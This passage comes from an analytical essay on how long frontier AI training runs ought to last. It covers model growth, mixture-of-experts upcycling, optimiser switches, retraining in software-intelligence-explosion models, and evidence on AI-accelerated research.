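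How long the network has already trained matters too. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments with models of up to a billion parameters, in which they either enlarged a trained model or switched it to new data. With D₁ for the tokens before the change and D₂ for the tokens after it, the final loss followed

loss = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

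where E is the part of the loss that no training can remove and the other letters are positive constants. The factor with D₁ is a head start: a better-trained model begins the second stage with a lower loss. But D₁ also appears in the exponent of D₂, where it makes each further token less useful. When they doubled a model from 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, it led at first, but a fresh model of the same size eventually overtook it.

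### The case for keeping the old network

The strongest results in favour of growth come from Microsoft Research Asia. In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a 17-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on about 600 billion tokens, then doubled its layers to make a 35-billion-parameter model. After another 300 billion tokens, they doubled the number of experts to reach 70 billion parameters and trained the model on a final 100 billion tokens. It averaged 64.2 on a set of benchmarks, 10.6% better than a model trained from scratch with as much compute as they had used since doubling the layers.

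That is the right comparison for a developer who already has the 17-billion-parameter model. But it does not count the training the grown model received before it grew, and the fresh model scored slightly lower than the 17-billion-parameter model had at that point. The result mainly shows that a developer loses a lot of training by discarding a well-trained network.

A developer who hasn't started yet should compare growing a model with training one from scratch on the same total compute. Wang and colleagues did this with a smaller model, which they grew from 3 to 6 billion parameters. The grown models did as well as the one trained from scratch or slightly better, unless the growth happened so late that little compute remained. The researchers advise spending roughly as much compute after the growth as before it.

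These results are more consistent with Liew and Kato's than they appear. Both studies find that a better-trained starting point gives a better model after a modest amount of further training, and that the drawback appears only when the second stage is long. Liew and Kato deepened their models by stacking a copy of all the layers on top of the originals. Wang and colleagues found that in well-trained networks this creates an abrupt jump in the middle, and that duplicating each layer in place works better. Stacking may therefore have made growth look worse than it needs to be, but it can't fully explain the drawback, because Liew and Kato also saw it when they widened models or only changed the data.

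### Adding experts and other new parts

Growing a network makes it larger but doesn't modernize its design. A better test of whether a run can adopt a new method is turning a dense model, which uses the whole network for every token, into a mixture-of-experts model. This is usually done by copying one block of each layer several times to create the experts, then adding a small router that chooses among them. The experts are identical at first, so the model works as before whichever ones the router chooses.

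Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, worked out when converting a dense model stops being useful. For a 1-billion-parameter model converted to eight experts, the break-even point is about 4 billion tokens. A fresh mixture-of-experts model trained on 4 billion tokens does as well as one trained on 4 billion as a dense model and another 4 billion after conversion, so the dense stage saved nothing. Bigger models reach this point sooner, and a large run today uses trillions of tokens. The benefit probably disappears because the experts start as copies of a well-trained block and are slow to become different from one another.

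*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) calls growth and conversion an "open secret" and lists several released models that used them, but Mallik and colleagues say growth is largely absent from production. Shravan's examples mostly begin with a finished smaller model, so they provide little evidence about whether a frontier run can be upgraded while in progress. One of them, Qwen1.5-MoE, roughly matched a 7-billion-parameter dense model at about a quarter of the training cost, but a mixture-of-experts model is cheaper to train than a dense one even without conversion.

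Shravan's own model grew in four stages from 1.78 billion to 119 billion parameters on a single machine with eight chips. The report gives no benchmark scores and no comparison with a model trained from scratch, so it shows only that the process is possible. It also describes several mistakes that broke something the run depended on while the checkpoint or loss still looked normal. One technique that had worked in models under a billion parameters failed at full size. Upgrading a run therefore risks losing it, and small trials may not reveal that risk.

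Developers can also add a component that the original design lacked. *Hidden Decoding at Scale* (2026) describes models that do extra computation for each token by using several embedding tables (the lists of numbers that stand for each token). The team added these during continued pre-training, going from one table to two, four and then eight. At each step they copied the existing tables so that the model would at first behave as before. This changes the architecture but replaces none of the original network.

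### New data, new schedules and new optimisers

Continued pre-training means training an existing model further, usually on different text, without changing the network's architecture. In Liew and Kato's experiments with code and mathematics, long earlier training also reduced the benefit of new data, but less than it reduced the benefit of enlarging the model. Mixing in 25% of the old data, a common way to stop the model from forgetting what it knew, didn't remove the effect.

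Adding parameters for the new material can also reduce forgetting. *SCALE* (2025) widened a model, froze its old parameters and trained the new ones on Korean web pages. The model lost less of its English than models enlarged by other methods, and learned Korean at least as well.

How easily a run can continue depends partly on its learning-rate schedule. The older cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually towards an end date that the developer chooses in advance. A warmup-stable-decay schedule holds the rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in a short final phase. The developer can continue training from any checkpoint in the constant phase, or lower the rate and finish early.

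Liew and colleagues found that the two schedules gave about equally good models, so keeping a run open to extension seems to sacrifice little quality. Wang and colleagues recommend growing a model before its learning rate starts to fall. But the right schedule doesn't prevent diminishing returns, which Liew and Kato still saw when they started from checkpoints saved while the learning rate was constant.

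Changing the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, looks riskier. AdamW and the newer Muon keep different running records of past adjustments. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) notes that Muon's records can't be converted exactly into AdamW's, and constructs an approximation for switching mid-run. OpenAI had a milder form of this problem after each surgery, so it trained for several hours with the learning rate at zero while the records adjusted.

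The measured penalty for switching optimisers is small, however. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found that models did best when both stages of training used the same optimiser. For a model pre-trained with Adam, further training on Wikipedia text cut perplexity, a measure of prediction error, to 71.0% of its starting value with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (October 2026) found little evidence of a lasting penalty in tests that included Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters. Both studies switched optimisers between pre-training and later training. A switch halfway through pre-training could be harder, but it would also leave more time to recover.

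### Which improvements can enter a run

A run should be able to adopt software speed-ups, new data and new post-training methods readily, a new schedule with some loss, and a new tokeniser hardly at all. The experiments suggest that optimisers are easier to change than one might expect, and that new architecture is easier to adopt when a developer can add a part than when an existing part has to be replaced.

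| Improvement | Can a run adopt it? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software for the same operations | Yes, after any checkpoint | Bugs and interruptions |
| Post-training methods | Yes, since they come last | Experiments are slower on very large networks |
| Training data | Yes | Smaller gains after long training, and some forgetting |
| Learning-rate schedule | Yes, while the rate is still constant | Little, but more once the rate has fallen |
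| Optimiser | Yes, at least between stages | A small loss at most |
| Extra layers, width, experts or other parts | Yes, but best early in a run | A fresh network may catch up |
| Replacement of core components | Seldom | Much of the earlier training |
| A new tokeniser | Hardly | The learned meaning of every input and output |

The placement of software and the tokeniser is based on how training works, not on these experiments. Faster code that performs the same operations does not change the network, though a less precise number format can change what the network learns, as DeepMind found with Gopher. A tokeniser splits text into tokens, and each token has its own learned entry in the embedding table. Adding a few tokens resembles adding inputs to OpenAI Five, but replacing them all would discard the table and give the later layers text split in ways they were not trained on.

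Distillation works even if the new network has an entirely different architecture, because it learns from the old one's outputs. OpenAI's Dota team saw this as an alternative to surgery and cited a robotics project at the company that had used a similar technique successfully. But the new network still starts from scratch, so distillation restarts training with help from the old network.

It is also easier to enlarge a model that is too small than to shrink one that is too big. BLOOM's developers couldn't have used growth to act on the Chinchilla result, because growth only makes networks bigger. They would have had to cut the model down and retrain it, as Nvidia did to make Minitron. A developer who is unsure of the right size therefore has more options after starting small.

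The experiment on Patel's website gives a rough idea of how much progress a run could adopt. In its largest models, newer data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain from data and recipes, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a run could adopt all the progress in data but none in recipes, the earlier formula for partial adoption would put the limit at about 12 months instead of 8.6. The true limit could be higher, because a run can also adopt some recipe changes, such as a new optimiser. It is more likely to be lower, because the formula assumes that new data helps an old network as much as a fresh one, and Liew and Kato found that it doesn't.

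## What happens to run length if algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down

All the limits so far assume steady progress. If progress speeds up, the best run length gets shorter, because it is the inverse of the growth rate. The table below uses threefold a year as the current rate of algorithmic progress. Doubling that growth rate gives ninefold a year, and halving it gives 1.7-fold. Chips improve by a factor of 1.35 a year in every row but the first.

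| Algorithmic progress | Yearly multiplier | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped, and chips stopped too | 1 | No limit |
| Stopped | 1 | 40 months |
| Half the current growth rate | 1.7 | 14.1 months |
| Current growth rate | 3 | 8.6 months |
| Twice the current growth rate | 9 | 4.8 months |
| Three times the current growth rate | 27 | 3.3 months |
| Efficiency doubles every month | 4,096 | 42 days |

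If neither methods nor chips improve, waiting only shortens the run, so the best plan is to start at once and train until the deadline. A shortage of data or impatient customers might still end the run early, but nobody with the same budget could overtake it by starting later.

The largest runs with known lengths take about 90 days, so algorithmic progress could speed up somewhat before developers would have to shorten them. A 90-day run would be the best length if methods improved 43-fold a year, which is 3.4 times the current growth rate. It would be twice the best length only at about seven times the current growth rate.

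Progress could also speed up during a run. Suppose a developer starts an 8.6-month run, and after three months algorithms begin to improve at three times the old rate. A rival with the same budget could wait another 2.2 months, train for 3.3 months, and finish on the same day with 8% more effective compute. If the rate had only doubled, the original run would have stayed ahead of any run started later.

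### Five doublings become six

Progress could speed up far more if AI systems took over AI research and each generation helped to build the next. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion if it comes from better methods without more chips. One objection is that training each generation takes months. Tom Davidson examines this objection in Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note.

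Davidson measures acceleration by how many times software must double in efficiency before the pace of progress doubles. His best guess is five, though it could be as low as two or more than ten. That guess leaves out training time. To include it, he divides each generation into improving the methods and then training a new model with them. The overall pace doubles only if both steps take half as long.

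Five doublings of efficiency halve the time needed to improve the methods. The developer can use a sixth doubling to halve the training time, by training an equally capable model with half the compute. Progress therefore still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace requires six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so it takes about 20% longer. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios. If one doubling of efficiency would otherwise double the pace, retraining means that two are needed.

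By Davidson's argument, runs get half as long every time the pace of progress doubles. The formula 1/g gives the same rule when only methods improve, but it comes from competition between early and late starters, which Davidson's argument does not involve.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, added this rule to a larger simulation. The simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast, and it holds the company's compute constant. The chance of fitting at least ten years of AI progress into one year was 19% with retraining and 17% without. The small rise may be due to chance, or it may occur because the rule makes progress slow down, as well as speed up, more gradually.

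Retraining has so little effect partly because acceleration in this simulation is usually mild. At the median settings, software must double about 20 times before the pace doubles, so one more doubling makes little difference.

### Why the spreadsheet gives a longer delay

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model, in which retraining causes a much longer delay. It starts with a company that has just used 10²⁹ FLOP over 100 days to train an AI that can do all its research. Methods are already doubling in efficiency about once a month, which Davidson puts at roughly ten times today's pace. From then on, the company uses half its compute to find better methods and half for further training.

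The further training makes little difference at first, because it adds to a model that has already trained for 100 days. Total effective training compute is 1.6 times its starting value after 60 days, 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200 days. These figures come from Davidson's table, and his text gives higher ones for 100 and 200 days. As the AI improves, it finds better methods faster, until the equations give infinite efficiency, though real software would reach some limit before then.

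In a second version, every improvement takes effect immediately, as a better prompt or a more efficient way of running the model might. The table shows how many months each version takes to reach infinity. The first column shows how many times efficiency must double for the pace of progress to double.

| Doublings needed | No retraining | 100-day first run | 30-day first run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
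| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long if the first run lasted 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasted 30. Davidson says this differs from his 20% estimate because that estimate assumes developers gradually shorten their runs as progress speeds up. The spreadsheet starts with progress already very fast and the company having only just finished a 100-day run.

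The formula for run length gives a best length of 42 days when efficiency doubles every month. A 100-day run then gets only 61% as much effective compute as a 42-day run, while a 30-day run gets 95%.

That doesn't explain why the delay is still twofold with a 30-day run. Part of the reason may be that the version with retraining uses only half its compute for research, while the other uses all of it. The true delay could also be longer than the spreadsheet's estimate. Despite the title of Davidson's note, the spreadsheet never models retraining from scratch. It adds new training to the old, which assumes that a network can adopt every new method without losing anything. Experiments on growing and converting networks don't support that assumption.

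Davidson thinks the spreadsheet is the better guide if AI takes over research suddenly, and the 20% estimate is better if the change is gradual. But a gradual change helps only if developers shorten their runs as it happens.

### Whether training can be compressed

Davidson's sixth doubling works only if a company can do half the training in half the time. He warns that retraining could slow progress much more if training can't be spread over enough chips.

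In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, the largest efficient run grows with the square of its duration. Each halving of the duration cuts that maximum to a quarter but the run's own compute only to a half, so the run's compute doubles as a share of the maximum.

Current clusters seem to have plenty of room to shorten their runs. Grok 3's run used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, while the threshold for a run of that length is about 10²⁸ FLOP. The same cluster could shorten its runs to about three days before reaching the threshold. The run in Davidson's spreadsheet, with 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, would use about eight times the threshold for its length.

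At this threshold, only a quarter as much compute fits efficiently into half the time, so halving a run's duration requires a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, or two doublings instead of one. Davidson's five doublings then become seven, and acceleration takes 40% longer instead of 20%. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, three are needed.

The threshold is very uncertain, but the assumption that training can be compressed into less time looks safe for clusters like Grok 3's and doubtful for the much larger ones Davidson considers.

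Research may also be hard to speed up. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up work and combining the results could hold back even millions of AI researchers.

### Progress that needs more compute

More basically, better methods may depend on ever larger training runs. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho points out that if most past gains came from methods that work better at larger scales, automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would lose much of that benefit. Researchers also need large experiments to find out which methods work. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

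This would also weaken Davidson's sixth doubling. A method that doubles efficiency in a 100-day run may save less in a 50-day run on the same chips, so the developer can't use the whole gain to shorten training.

Ho says that existing models of an intelligence explosion don't explicitly count larger training runs as a source of better methods. Davidson and Houlden make a rough allowance for this. Their key parameter, r, is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. They cut their estimate of r from 3 to 1.7 because image classifiers improved more slowly when measured at a fixed level of capability. Another correction, for ideas getting harder to find, brings it to 1.2. A slightly larger allowance for compute would push r below 1, so progress would slow down over time and runs would get longer.

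But Ho also thinks that the rate of past progress used in estimates of r, about threefold a year, is too low. His guess of tenfold would raise the estimates several times over. Automated researchers might also find better data, which may depend less on scale, or methods that humans have missed. Overall, he expects AI to speed up progress, but he puts the chance of something as extreme as a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year at only about 15%.

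### Whether AI is already speeding up research

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They were confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

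Outsiders can't check much of this. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny notes that the redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, which would be the most useful figures for calculating run lengths. The public evidence is mainly a benchmark index, on which Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Across all developers' models, the figure is 1.4. METR also found that AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

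Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the pace of overall progress if training compute grows no faster than before. Algorithmic progress must more than double because it has to supply all the extra growth. Cotra works at METR but did not work on this assessment.

The same reasoning gives the best run length. The table is based on the assumptions that training compute grows 4.2-fold a year throughout and that methods were improving threefold a year before the acceleration.

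| Pace of overall progress | Implied yearly multiplier for methods | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 3 | 8.6 months |
| 1.3 times as fast (low end of METR's range) | 6.4 | 5.6 months |
| 1.4 times as fast (all developers) | 8.3 | 5.0 months |
| Twice as fast (METR's estimate) | 38 | 3.1 months |
| 3 times as fast (high end of METR's range) | 480 | 1.9 months |

At METR's central estimate, the best run length is almost exactly 90 days, which is how long the largest known runs took. These lengths are probably too short for pre-training, because much of the gain on benchmarks may come from post-training, and gains from post-training give little reason to delay the start of a pre-training run.

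Cotra also estimates that AI must be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, since they still have to wait for experiments. Staff informally report a 12-fold speed-up, but such reports are weak evidence. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing, and cited earlier research showing that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Epoch AI's less subjective measure is the share of working days on which contributors to OpenAI's Codex software merged "very-high-effort" code, which rose from about 2% to 8% in the year to mid-2026.

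METR's report led the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to shorten its forecasts sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that progress at Anthropic is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

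The forecast depends heavily on a report whose main evidence is secret, and Lifland and colleagues say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. But if they are right, the rate of algorithmic progress could change within a single long run. An 8.6-month run that started in December 2026 would end in August 2027, and such AI would arrive in July or September according to one of their simpler extrapolations. A developer who takes the forecast seriously has a good reason to keep runs short.

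### Compute thresholds and slow runs

Algorithmic progress also weakens laws that restrict training above a fixed amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that at threefold progress a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100 chips in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later. *The Closing Window* therefore argues that governments would have to keep lowering a threshold meant to block dangerous models, and would probably have to restrict AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months. But slower research makes long runs more worthwhile. A developer with a tenth of the chips used in a 90-day run can match its compute by training for 900 days. At current rates of progress, the 900-day run yields only 30% of the effective compute of a well-timed run on the same budget. If algorithms stopped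 improving but chips continued to improve, it would yield 96%. A government that restricted research would therefore have to monitor smaller clusters and add up the compute they use for training over years.
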